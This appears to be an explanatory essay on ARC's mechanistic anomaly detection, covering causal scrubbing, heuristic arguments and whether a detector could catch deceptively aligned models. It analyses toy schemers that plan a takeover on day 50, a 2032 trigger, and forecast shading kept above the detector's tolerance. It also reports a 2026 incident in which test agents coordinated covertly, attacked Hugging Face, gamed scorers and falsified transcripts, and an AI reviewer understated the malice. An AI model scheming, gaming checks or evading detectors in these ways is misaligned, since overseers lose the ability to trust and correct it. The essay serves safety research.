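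*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) divides a hypothesis into three parts: the network's full graph of computations, a simpler graph that supposedly explains the behaviour, and a map from the parts of the simple graph to parts of the network. Suppose a network reports whether the sum of two numbers is even. The hypothesis is that one unit registers whether the first number is even, another does the same for the second, and the output compares them. To test this on the input (4, 7), a researcher replaces the first unit's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is even, such as (10, 2). They replace the second unit's activation with its activation on an input whose second number is odd. They also replace every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network still reports that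 the sum is odd. If the first unit also carries other information that the output uses, such as the size of the number, the answers will get worse. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that the full procedure is recursive and intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the supposed explanation.

Causal scrubbing applies the presumption of independence by experiment rather than by calculation. Suppose y = (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have mean 0 and variance 1. If the hypothesis treats them as unrelated, the researcher draws x₁ from one random input and x₂ from another, and the average of y drops from 4 to 2. The difference comes from the correlation that the hypothesis left out.

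Causal scrubbing establishes only that an explanation is sufficient. A hypothesis that every detail of the network matters would pass, since it allows no replacement that could change anything. To be useful for detecting anomalies, causal scrubbing would need an additional rule favouring small explanations. It is also the most permissive of the three kinds of test that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* compares.

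Causal scrubbing is a permissive test, but explanations of networks still have trouble passing it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied language models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes their internal circuits easier to trace. The paper describes its circuits as "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", and validates them with a milder test that replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages. Causal scrubbing can also require too much computation, because an activation can influence the output along many paths, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) therefore calls the method impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, and its own algorithm considers only hypotheses in which each path either matters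 or doesn't.

### The same reason or a different one

Both candidates describe how a behaviour comes about, but they don't specify how to count the reasons for it or when two cases share a reason. The answer can seem obvious in everyday terms. In one of ARC's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and think that the character doesn't. Most people would call these different reasons.

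Xu told Filan he expected there to be "no such thing as one mechanism as distinct from other mechanisms" in a network, so nobody could count the mechanisms in a program. He expected them to be layered and messy, with one splitting into two and one of those interacting with a third. He thought of a heuristic argument as roughly a set of mechanisms and the relations between them. Without clear boundaries between mechanisms, a detector cannot check the one in use against an approved list. ARC planned instead to test how much of a behaviour an explanation still accounts for after parts of the explanation are removed.

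What counts as the same reason also depends on how detailed the explanation is. Filan gave the example of a ball rolling down a frictionless ramp. Its speed at the bottom depends only on the height of the ramp, because energy is conserved. This argument works for both a straight ramp and one with loops, although the forces on the ball differ. It does not work for a ball that someone places at the bottom and pushes to exactly the same speed. A detector that used the energy explanation would therefore treat all the ramps as normal and flag the pushed ball as an anomaly, as it should. If it instead used an explanation that followed the forces from moment to moment, it would flag every new shape of ramp.

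Xu hoped that networks would have explanations of the first kind. A model that has learned to add should still count as doing the same thing when it receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, because it uses the same algorithm. Filan was not convinced that this would carry over to more general reasoning. Someone learning chess has to think about new things, such as tempo and position, and is reasoning as before only at a very high level of abstraction. At that level, Filan said, a model that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also reasoning as before when it finally gets one. Xu called the objection extremely valid. A detector that relies on a coarse explanation can miss a defection, while one that relies on a very fine explanation raises an alarm whenever anything new happens, and the word "mechanism" does not specify which level in between is right.

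Filan raised a harder version of the problem. Suppose a camera and a scale both indicate that the diamond is in place because the AI has tampered with both. One could explain both readings with a single mechanism, the AI's desire to make the diamond appear to be there. If the AI is good at getting what it wants, this desire makes both readings highly likely. In the reference set, the AI might also have wanted this and achieved it by protecting the diamond, so the readings would have the same reason in both cases.

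Xu answered that mechanisms have to be more detailed. An AI wanting something does not imply that the action it took will bring it about. A full explanation has to include how the action worked, which in this case was by changing the camera's reading and, separately, the scale's. That is different from a diamond causing both. When Filan pressed him, Xu granted that there was a "compelling sense" in which "your AI wanted X, therefore X" should be a valid argument. He found this area confusing, but thought it became simpler if one considered only predictors and set aside AIs that choose actions.

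Xu's demand for detail works for the tampering case, where the two routes to the readings are physically different, but it is less clear what justifies the demand in general. Christiano and colleagues' scoring idea favours the shorter of two explanations that account for the behaviour equally well. For a capable agent, "it wanted X" might cover thousands of different actions in a few words. Someone would still have to show from the weights that the agent tends to get what it wants. That argument could be very long, but they would only have to make it once. Goals could therefore return as parts of a mechanistic explanation, even though the proposal was meant to avoid identifying them. Restricting the method to predictors postpones this problem, but the deceptive predictor in ARC's paperclip example also chooses its outputs for their effects.

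### When the explanation holds and the diamond is gone

Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, objected in the comments on ARC's post that even a good explanation of a predictor might explain the wrong thing. There are two explanations of why the forecasts on the reference set show a diamond. People care about the first, which Kumar labelled ɸ and which is about the world: there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor models such things roughly as people do. The detector instead checks the second, π, which is about the predictor: these circuits turn inputs of this kind into forecasts of this kind.

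The two agree on the reference set, but they might differ on other inputs. What looked like the predictor's version of object permanence (the idea that things continue to exist and stay the same when nobody disturbs them) may have been only a group of circuits that behaved similarly on the reference set. Or the predictor may have a concept close to "diamond" that people would reject if they understood it. On some new input, π could still explain the forecast even though the diamond was gone. Kumar traced the problem to the use of mechanistic explanations, which do not refer to diamonds in the world. Dretske's account suggests that this matters because an explanation that omits how a state came to indicate diamonds may also omit what makes it a state about diamonds.

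Vikrant Varma, another commenter, suggested a more hostile version. The predictor's behaviour might depend on an alien philosophy with a notion of object permanence that people would not accept, and a robber that was a highly capable AI could exploit the difference.

Christiano replied that ɸ, as Kumar had stated it, was not a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument has to spell out which activations are correlated and why this leads to forecasts like a person's; it is not enough to assert that the predictor works. He was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts were arbitrarily strange. He also did not mind if some explanations covered both the reference set and the theft, as long as another covered the reference set but failed on the theft, because the detector would search for that one.

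He doubted that Kumar's situation could arise. He asked what would be happening in the world to make the diamond seem undisturbed, and what circuits and explanation could naturally cover both this case and the ordinary one. He similarly asked Varma what the alien notion was and how the model implemented it. He allowed them to invent the physics. He tentatively believed that the method works and that nobody would therefore find a concrete counterexample, but he said nobody could settle this without a satisfactory notion of heuristic argument.

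A crude predictor comes close to what he asked for. Suppose it has learned only that a bright object on the pedestal stays there unless the footage shows someone removing it. A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The predictor applies its normal rule and correctly forecasts that the picture will not change. The explanation of its forecast still holds, even though the diamond is gone. More training on camera footage would not help, because the forecast is already correct.

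Christiano answers that the predictor doesn't know about the swap in this case, and ELK only requires a model to report what it knows. A search for plans is also not especially likely to favour such a swap, since the prediction is that the diamond will stay on camera anyway. ARC is worried about theft that a system plans by modelling how the tampering will work, and the detector could find that model. This is a reasonable limit on the problem, but it makes "the normal reason" a weaker guarantee than the diamond story suggests, because it can rule out only tampering that the predictor represents.

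Kumar's second objection, which applies to this answer, is that the approach could be unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond, knows that the diamond is not safe, and makes the forecast for the usual reason. But no such case is possible if ARC defines what a predictor knows in terms of explanations, so that knowing about the danger automatically means the usual explanation does not apply.

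Christiano disagreed. He acknowledged that the approach rests on the "fuzzier philosophical claim" that a model does not know anything odd is happening if every small heuristic argument that explains its behaviour on the training set also applies to the new input. He thought people could look for exceptions using their ordinary sense of "know". They could also avoid the word and look for a plausible case in which gradient descent produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, but no heuristic argument distinguishes this from normal behaviour. Once someone had a working method, they could test it on models with known tampering.

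The second of these is the strongest reply, because the failure it describes would matter however knowledge is defined. But it does not yet make the approach testable. To show that no heuristic argument distinguishes the two cases, a critic would need to know what counts as a heuristic argument. Under Christiano's research method, a single plausible story of failure is enough to reject an algorithm. The critics had a story, but they could not complete it because the algorithm lacked a definition of a heuristic argument.

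### A working rule in place of a definition

ARC had still not supplied that definition by 2025. *Competing with sampling* says, "We do not have a formal definition of 'mechanistic.'" ARC used the word loosely to describe estimators that deduce a network's average output from its structure. It suggested checking whether a method avoids random sampling, a rule of thumb it admitted was not entirely correct.

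The same post shows how easily a formal statement can miss the intended idea. ARC wanted to say that every network has a short explanation from which an estimator can calculate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would in the same time. The first version could be satisfied trivially by an explanation that just stated the answer. ARC therefore required the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question from a large family of questions about the network, so that a short explanation could not list all the answers. The revised statement still requires the estimator to be mechanistic, a term defined only informally.

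In 2026, a researcher at ARC again used "mechanistic" without a clear definition in a personal overview of its work. The overview's rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. If two neurons were correlated on 100 sampled inputs, one may not conclude that they are correlated in general. By this standard, causal scrubbing would not seem to be mechanistic, because it tests a hypothesis by measuring how the altered network performs on sampled inputs.

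The rule allows random choices but forbids generalising from a random sample. Suppose someone wants the average, over all numbers up to 2³⁰, of a function that is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. They start by presuming that the values balance out and are unrelated. They may then pick numbers at random and calculate the function for each, provided that each result changes only its own term in the average and not their expectations about the other numbers.

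The rule has an exception for data about the world. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often users will ask for help with homework, so ARC has to learn this from examples. The overview justifies the exception on the grounds that gradient descent has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the rest of nature in that way. The rule is therefore partly a precaution against deception by the network.

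Researchers can use a working rule like this to choose which methods to pursue, but a detector can't use it to determine whether two forecasts have the same reason. According to the overview, nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and the overview's author could not begin to explain how the method would work. Some colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside while it worked on explaining why models get a low loss.

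## How the test for an unusual reason works

Nobody has built a detector that carries out ARC's proposal in full, but the steps are definite enough to follow on small examples. ARC's 2022 post starts with a function f that turns each input into a single number. The number is some property of the model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. Across the reference set, f varies around its average, E[f]. When a new input x* arrives, the problem is to work out how much of the deviation

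f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain why f varies on the reference set, and how much comes from something else.

Suppose f = 10u + 0.1v, where u and v are two quantities that the model computes. On the reference set they are unrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The first term contributes 100 to the variance of f and the second 0.01, so v accounts for about 0.01 percent of the variation. On a new input, u is 0.5 and v is 100. f then deviates from its mean by 5 + 10 = 15, which is unremarkable for a quantity whose standard deviation is about 10. But two-thirds of that deviation comes from v, which accounted for almost none of the variation on the reference set.

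A simpler method would also work in this example, because a v of 100 would stand out in a search for unusual activations. Eric Neyman of ARC, in *Heuristic Arguments*, gave two reasons for wanting more than a basic outlier detector. Such a detector treats every direction in the activations as equally important, so it can flag an extreme value that has no effect on the output. It can also miss an anomaly in a combination of activations. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 in the reference set. On a new input the product might be −1, even though each activation, and each pair of them, has values that occurred many times before. ARC hopes to find the features that cause the good behaviour first, perhaps a product like this one, and then check whether those features also predict the result on x*.

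### Searching for an explanation that fails

The first step is to find an explanation π of the behaviour on the reference set. π will usually contain many mechanisms. ARC imagines that a predictor might have a thousand rules of thumb for why an image stays the same from one frame to the next. Some of the mechanisms in π may be bad. Even if nobody tampered with a sensor in any reference example, tampering may have had a small chance of occurring, and the fullest explanation would then include it. Checking whether π as a whole covers the new output is therefore not enough, because an output that came from tampering could pass.

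Developers do not know which mechanisms are bad. If they prepared the reference set carefully, though, they may be able to put a ceiling on how much of the behaviour the bad ones explain in total. They choose a tolerance, ε, above that ceiling. ARC calls a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the reference set. Each of these is a candidate for the complete set of good mechanisms. For a new output, the detector calculates how much each candidate explains and keeps the lowest figure. If the mechanisms never overlap and have shares p₁, …, p_N, the rule is

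score(x*) = min over S of (the fraction of the output on x* that S explains)

where S ranges over every set of mechanisms whose shares add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The true set of good mechanisms is always one of the candidates, because the bad ones account for less than ε. The score therefore cannot exceed the fraction of the output that good mechanisms produced. If the explanation is right and ε is large enough, a high score guarantees that good mechanisms produced a large fraction of the output. The test doesn't require anyone to identify which mechanisms are good.

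Suppose three mechanisms, A, B and C, account for 97 percent, 2.95 percent and 0.05 percent of the behaviour, and ε is 0.1 percent. A candidate must then cover at least 99.9 percent of it.

| Mechanisms kept | Share covered | Plausibly good? | Explains an output from B? | Explains an output from C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | 99.95% | Yes | Yes | No |
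| A and C | 97.05% | No | | |
| A alone | 97% | No | | |
| B and C | 3% | No | | |

B alone and C alone cover even less. When a new output comes from C, the candidate that keeps only A and B explains none of it, so the score is 0 and the detector flags the output. When an output comes from B, both candidates explain it fully, so the score is 1 and the output passes. An output that comes 60 percent from A and 40 percent from C would score 0.6, and developers would have to decide how low a score must be for the detector to flag it.

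The result depends heavily on ε. At 0.01 percent, only the full explanation qualifies, and an output from C passes. At 5 percent, A qualifies by itself, and the detector flags every output from B. Developers therefore need an ε above the total share of the bad mechanisms and below the share of each good mechanism they want the model to keep using.

In his interview with Filan, Xu described the same test using 99.9 percent of the variance in the model's behaviour. He looked for an assumption that barely weakens the explanation of the reference set but makes the new output impossible to explain. One example is the assumption that the camera and the scale never malfunction at the same time. It is wrong in at most one case in a thousand, so the reference set can still be explained almost as well. But if someone has interfered with both instruments, the assumption leaves their agreement completely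 unexplained.

The detector flags C only because it is rare, so C might be harmless. Christiano described an extreme case of this problem. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important mechanisms drive the behaviour, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. On some input, the diamond stays on camera because of type 79927168. A sub-explanation that leaves out this type still covers 1 − ε of the behaviour, so the detector cannot distinguish this type from tampering.

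Every other type is equally rare, so in this case the detector would flag every normal output. In general, if each output comes from one mechanism, the share of normal outputs that the detector flags cannot exceed the number of mechanisms times ε. With a thousand mechanisms and an ε of one in a billion, that is at most one in a million. Christiano thought these false alarms would be mild and manageable. He suggested making ε smaller, which requires a cleaner reference set. Alternatively, developers could ask the AI for a range of plans that rely on the various mechanisms about as often as the reference set does. Leaving out any one normal type would then have little effect on the range as a whole, but leaving out tampering would have a large effect if most of the plans relied on it.

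### Why each term must apply everywhere

The test also needs a limit on what can count as a sub-explanation. If the detector could use any rule that sorts cases into explained and unexplained, then for every new input x* it could use the rule that counts every case except x* as explained. That rule covers the whole reference set and fails on x*, so the detector would flag every new input.

This is why ARC wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum. Leaving out a term for the new input also means leaving it out for every reference example that depends on it. To leave an output from A unexplained, the detector would have to drop A for the reference examples too, which would leave 97 percent of the behaviour unexplained. This keeps the detector from flagging common mechanisms as unusual.

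*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) describes the rule as flagging an input if any explanation works on the trusted data but not on that input, "within a certain search space". If that space contains every possible rule, the detector flags everything. If it contains too few options, for example because A and C always come as a single unit, the detector won't flag an output from C.

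Real explanations do not divide as neatly as A, B and C, as Christiano acknowledged. In the earlier network, which computes y = (x₁ + x₂)² from two inputs that are always equal, each input's variance contributes 1 to the average output of 4, and their correlation contributes 2. One way to leave out x₁ is to replace it with its average, 0. This removes both its own contribution and the correlation's, because a constant cannot be correlated with anything, so the average output falls from 4 to 1. Leaving out x₂ has the same effect. By this measure, each input accounts for 75 percent of the behaviour, for a total of 150 percent. A detector needs a rule for dividing the joint contribution before it can determine which sub-explanations cover 99.9 percent.

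In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano wrote that work on cumulant propagation had given ARC a clearer idea of how to attribute an effect to part of an explanation. ARC was then working on the special case in which propagating covariances accurately predicts how much a model's output varies, and the general case remained open. In a later post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi wrote that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for comparing new cases with a set of examples.

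### Whether the test needs a second AI

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on ARC's post, suspected that the proposal needed a second AI to judge the first. If so, developers might need a third AI to check whether the second was inspecting the first in the usual way or had been tricked by an edge case. If they could trust the second AI without a third, they would probably understand reasoning systems well enough not to need the second either.

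Christiano replied that there was not supposed to be a second AI. The detector searches for an explanation of the behaviour on the reference set, and for a sub-explanation that covers nearly all of that behaviour but fails on the new input. He described both searches as problems in NP, meaning that a computer can check a solution quickly, however hard it is to find. Similarly, a sudoku can be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid without trusting the person who filled it in.

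He did not expect to run these searches with the same techniques that produced the model. He agreed that developers who did so would face further problems of deceptive alignment, but said it would still help that they could formally verify the AI's answers. He also agreed with Steiner that simply training another AI to report whether something seemed weird would not be progress.

This answers half of Steiner's objection. When the search finds a sub-explanation that covers 99.9 percent of the reference behaviour and fails on the new input, anyone can verify the alarm. When the search finds nothing, such a sub-explanation may still exist, and an untrustworthy searcher could let a bad output through by reporting nothing. In the example with A, B and C, a short calculation shows that no set without B covers more than 97.05 percent, so an output from B is normal. When the parts of an explanation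 interact, finding nothing is weaker evidence that an output is normal, unless someone can prove that the search overlooked nothing.

### How anyone knows that the reference set is clean

Even a perfect search would depend on the reference set, and descriptions of the method generally assume that this set is clean. Jenner and colleagues treat behaviour on the trusted inputs as normal "by assumption". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a defender who receives a trained network, knows nothing about how it was trained, and has samples on which it is "known to behave normally". Neyman assumes that the model does exactly what its developers want on every reference example.

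This can be hard to verify even for simple physical tasks. Neyman recalled an experiment in which OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. If people had used that camera to choose examples of successful grasps, they would have included sensor tampering in the reference set.

When Filan raised the possibility that an AI is always trying to make a diamond appear to be there, Xu said he did not quite know how to establish that the clean set was clean. He suggested a chain of comparisons that starts with a policy (the part of an AI system that chooses actions) with random weights. Such a policy cannot carry out any coherent plan, let alone hack every sensor, so if a diamond appears on camera, there is a diamond. Developers would then test whether diamonds appear on camera for the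 same reason under a more sophisticated policy.

The starting point is convincing, but the later links are weaker. A random policy never defends a diamond competently, so the first policy that does might look anomalous for a harmless reason. Small errors could also add up, because if each comparison lets 0.1 percent of the behaviour go unexplained, a thousand comparisons could in the worst case let all of it change. Each link also relies on the same test that the reference set is supposed to make possible.

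Xu considered a million clean samples drawn independently from the same source as future cases. If people can recognise bad behaviour when it occurs, somebody would probably have seen it if the model behaved badly much more often than once in a million inputs. For a model that behaves badly on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no examples in a million samples is about e^(−1,000,000p), which is 5 percent for a rate of three in a million. Without a detector, a model with that rate could still behave badly about 3,000 times in a billion uses. Xu hoped the detector would catch these cases, because the mechanism behind them would be missing from the million samples.

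He also expected a false alarm rate of around one in a million, even if the detector flagged everything new, because a harmless mechanism that came up much more often would already have appeared among the samples. This reasoning holds for a single rare mechanism, but many of them together can produce far more alarms. If a billion harmless mechanisms were equally common, a million samples would include at most 0.1 percent of them, and at least 99.9 percent of later cases would involve one that the detector had never seen. The estimate also requires later inputs to come from the same source as the samples, so it doesn't cover a model that waits for a sign of deployment before it defects.

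Xu described a simple way to maintain the reference set in a world that does not change too fast. Developers approve every mechanism that occurred in training and flag everything else. People take as long as they need to inspect each flagged case, and if they find it harmless, they add its mechanism to the approved list. Because a network's mechanisms may have no clear boundaries, in practice developers would probably add the case itself to the reference set and look for a new explanation of the whole set.

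Adding one approved case to the reference set may not stop the detector from flagging the same mechanism again. In a set of a million examples, a mechanism that appears once accounts for about one millionth of the behaviour, so with ε at 0.1 percent, a sub-explanation could still leave it out. Developers would need to add roughly a thousand similar cases or lower ε. For the same reason, an inspector who wrongly approved one case of tampering would not make tampering count as normal.

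New sensors require similar work. If a vault has five cameras and someone installs a sixth, the existing reference set defines a safe diamond only in terms of the first five. Xu expected the AI to ignore the new camera until developers supplied clean examples that included it. They could use the old cameras to check those examples, as long as they did not replace all the cameras at once.

### What the records of current agents contain

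The records of a model's past work are a convenient but risky source for a large reference set. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

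METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, so those on the board made up at least 1 percent of the total. If a developer had used these runs as a reference set with a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the share of runs with unsanctioned coordination would have been at least ten times the tolerance. That gap is large, even though the share of runs is only a rough guide to the share of behaviour that needs explaining.

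The behaviour also occurred outside this test. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and OpenAI has said that agents used such boards in training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also calls reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, "a common problem in training and evaluations".

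No value of ε works well when contamination is this high. Suppose tampering accounts for 4 percent of a behaviour, one legitimate mechanism for 93.05 percent, and another for 2.95 percent. With ε at 0.1 percent, no candidate can leave out the tampering, so the detector treats it as normal. With ε at 5 percent, the detector flags the tampering, but it also flags every output that depends on the rarer legitimate mechanism.

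Developers could try to remove the bad runs from the reference set first, but they would have to specify the misconduct in advance, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. METR and OpenAI found most of the relevant runs, and METR estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. But OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts by searching for the name of the storage area that held the board, which it could do only because it already knew what had happened there.

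The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries falsified this way. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler falsifications. When the agents wrote about tampering, their reasoning concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. Mechanistic anomaly detection would use a model's activations, which these agents did not alter, but people would still rely on transcripts to decide which runs were clean.

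Most transcripts were also very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so METR delegated much of the reading to a second AI, like Steiner's. This was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent to look again, it suggested that the first review might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no specific evidence that either reviewer was lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

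A smaller set that people check by hand would avoid some of these problems, but it has drawbacks. Ten thousand clean samples can only show that the rate of bad behaviour is below about three in ten thousand, and a narrower set makes more ordinary situations look new. Matolcsi thought it "probably impossible" to build a training set that is diverse enough for the method and contains no misaligned behaviour, since a deceptive model may already have committed small subversive acts that nobody noticed. That may be too pessimistic for a diamond that people can go and look at, but METR's findings support him for agents that work at length on computer systems they can alter.

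## A model that behaves well until it can defect

A deceptively aligned model is the hardest case for the method. People can check every example in the reference set and find nothing wrong, even though the model already has the same aim in those examples as when it defects.

### The paperclip predictor

ARC considered this case using the network that predicts videos but wants paperclips. ARC expected the honest predictions and the later lies to involve the same parts of the network, so a detector could not just look for a part that had never been active. ARC hoped instead that the output would vary for different reasons in the two cases. During training, the network always decides to predict accurately, so its predictions vary only because its beliefs about the world do. When the network defects, its predictions depend on which lie would help the robot rebellion.

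In a toy version, the network outputs +1 to forecast that a diamond will appear on camera and −1 to forecast an empty pedestal. Let b be the forecast it believes and s the forecast that would lead to the most paperclips. Let d be its decision, which is 1 for honesty and 0 for defection. The output is then

f = d × b + (1 − d) × s

On the reference set, d is always 1, so f equals b. After deployment, the network comes to believe that robots will take the diamond, so b is −1. It decides to help them, so d is 0. It also forecasts a diamond, so s and f are both +1.

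An explanation that includes how the network computes d accounts for both the whole reference set and the new forecast. A sub-explanation that just sets d to 1 accounts for the reference set equally well but implies that the new forecast should have been −1. The detector scores an output by the sub-explanation that accounts for it least well, so it flags this forecast.

Nothing in the calculation identifies d as a decision about honesty. ARC illustrated this with a predictor that tries to be accurate but suspects that it is in a simulation built to influence predictors like itself. On ordinary inputs it predicts normally. At a key moment, it may conclude that the simulators are about to exploit their influence by introducing errors, and change its prediction to match. This predictor isn't lying and has no hidden aim, so a definition of deception probably wouldn't cover it. ARC expected it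 to be a mechanistic anomaly for the same reason as the paperclip predictor.

### A plan for day 50

Filan put a similar case to Xu. Whenever the model has to act, it goes over the same plan, which is to play nice every day until day 50 and then take over the world. It checks the date and does whatever is planned for that day. Filan doubted that the takeover would be a mechanistic anomaly, since the model follows the plan in the same way on day 50 as on day 3.

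Xu reduced the plan to a single check. Developers train the model up to day 40 and then use it until day 60. Every day the model checks whether the date is earlier than day 50, and if not, it kills everyone. Xu imagined someone who can see this program and wants to know why the model never harmed anybody in training. The program has a branch that leads to murder, so the good record needs explaining. An argument that treated both results of the check as equally likely would give 40 peaceful days a probability of (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. To account for the record, the explanation has to include the lemma (an intermediate step in an argument) that the check always comes out true in training.

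On day 50 the check returns false, so the lemma no longer holds. Xu would call this a different mechanism. The detector can flag it without any information that the other branch leads to murder.

Days 41 to 49 are new to the model too, and a detector for unusual inputs might flag them. But the check returns true on those days, so an explanation that fixes its result at "true" still accounts for what the model does.

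*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests in earlier years would not reveal the problem. Hilton was concerned with such failures, which are too rare for sampling to find but can become much more likely when the inputs change.

The rule that catches these models also raises false alarms, as Xu conceded. He hoped to flag anything that stayed essentially constant in training and then took a different value. Suppose that every training example comes from 2023 or earlier and developers deploy a harmless model in 2024. A sub-explanation that fixes "the year is 2023 or earlier" covers the reference set but fails on any output that depends on the new date. Filan pointed out that a date can affect many things. Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023, which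 no user had done during its training.

By this test, a harmless model in its first new year looks the same as Hilton's model in 2032, because in both cases something that never changed in training has changed and affected the output. Developers can reduce false alarms by testing a narrow property of the output, such as whether a diamond appears on camera, which doesn't depend on the date at the top of a report. They can also add approved cases from each new year to the reference set. This would not hide the trigger in Hilton's model, because its check for 2032 would give the same result in every approved case from 2024 to 2031. The detector would still raise an alarm in 2032, but by then inspectors might have dismissed a similar one every January for eight years.

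### The same reason all along

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, objected in 2025 that a schemer arguably attacks its developers for the same reason it cooperated in training. In both cases, it does whatever is most useful at the time for gaining power in the long run. As with Filan's chess example, whether the attack counts as anomalous depends on how broadly one describes the reason. Matolcsi allowed that some definition might catch schemers without many false alarms, but never understood why ARC believed that one had to exist.

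For the day-50 model, at least, it is possible to compare the descriptions directly.

| Why the model acts as it does | Accounts for days 1–40? | Accounts for days 41–49? | Accounts for day 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does whatever best serves its long-term aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It cooperates because its check comes out "not yet" | Yes | Yes | No |
| It does what it did on a list of past days | Yes | No | No |

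The coarse description in the top row would not flag the takeover. The detector can instead use the middle row, which also covers days 1 to 40 but fails on day 50. The bottom row would flag every new day, but it is not a legitimate sub-explanation because the detector can only keep or drop steps in the model's own computation, and none of those steps uses a list of past days.

The coarse description, "it does whatever serves its aim", is incomplete without the check. To deduce that the model will cooperate on day 12, we also need to know that cooperating served its aim that day because it did not yet think it could win. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* makes this point about takeovers in general. The AI's belief that it can now succeed, which it never held during training, is a crucial part of the explanation for what it does. Once the explanation includes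 that belief, the detector can fix it at its training value and test whether the explanation still works.

This is a good answer if the network has a distinct step that computes whether it can succeed. Xu's model has one by construction, but a trained network might not. In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, an ARC researcher warned against reasoning that because no single neuron can be deceptively aligned, studying neurons one at a time is safe. Deceptive alignment, like any other thinking, arises from how the neurons interact. An explanation can therefore be too fine-grained as well as too coarse. It has to treat the judgement "I could succeed now" as one thing that can stay constant or change, even if thousands of neurons contribute to it. Choosing that level of description may already require some view about what an agent's reasoning consists of.

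### Replacing the decision with a constant

Varma raised a related problem in the comments on ARC's post. Deceptive reasoning might cause some of the variation in the model's outputs during training, for instance because the model had learned from the post how the detector worked. A full explanation of the training behaviour would then include that reasoning, so a later betrayal would appear to have a familiar cause.

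Christiano was not sure he fully understood the example, but he thought the method could handle it. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its developers, and on the reference set it always decides to tell the truth. A good explanation has to include this decision to match the model's behaviour. But since the decision is always the same on the reference set, replacing it with the constant "tell the truth" gives exactly the same behaviour there. This step sets d to 1 in the toy example. On a new input where the model decides to lie, the sub-explanation with the constant can't explain the output, so the detector flags it.

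By this argument, the amount of scheming in training does not matter. Even if the model spent most of its computation deciding whether to defect, the detector could drop all of that computation if the conclusion was always the same.

The argument fails if the decision already varied in training. Varma's wording suggests such a case, since a conclusion that never changes cannot make outputs vary. Suppose the model commits small subversive acts, shading its forecasts when it judges that nobody will check them. Its output is f = b + m, where b is its honest forecast, now a number with variance 1, and m is the shading. Suppose m is unrelated to b and has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is 0.01. Replacing m with its average would leave about 1 percent of the variation unexplained. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the detector cannot drop m, so every acceptable sub-explanation includes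 it. If the model later shades a forecast by 5, every acceptable sub-explanation accounts for the result, and the output passes.

An ordinary outlier detector would easily catch this case, because 5 is fifty times the usual size of m. The test for an unusual reason misses it because the amount is extreme but the reason is not new.

If the standard deviation of m were only 0.02, the shading would account for about 0.04 percent of the variation. The detector could drop the shading and would flag the large lie. Subversion in training therefore defeats the test only when it exceeds the tolerance. OpenAI's agents used unauthorised message boards in training, which suggests that the amount of subversion could be substantial.

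A decision to say something false can also vary for innocent reasons. An honest model writes fiction, bluffs in a card game, or translates a politician's false claim. An explanation that treats the decision as a constant "tell the truth" would not account for these cases. The detector would need an explanation that separates the considerations behind the decision, so that it could let "the user asked for a story" vary while fixing "nobody will catch me" at its training value. If the network combines these considerations into one estimate of whether a false statement is a good idea, that estimate will have varied throughout training, and it may be hard to find anything in it to hold constant.

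### Triggers that the model chooses

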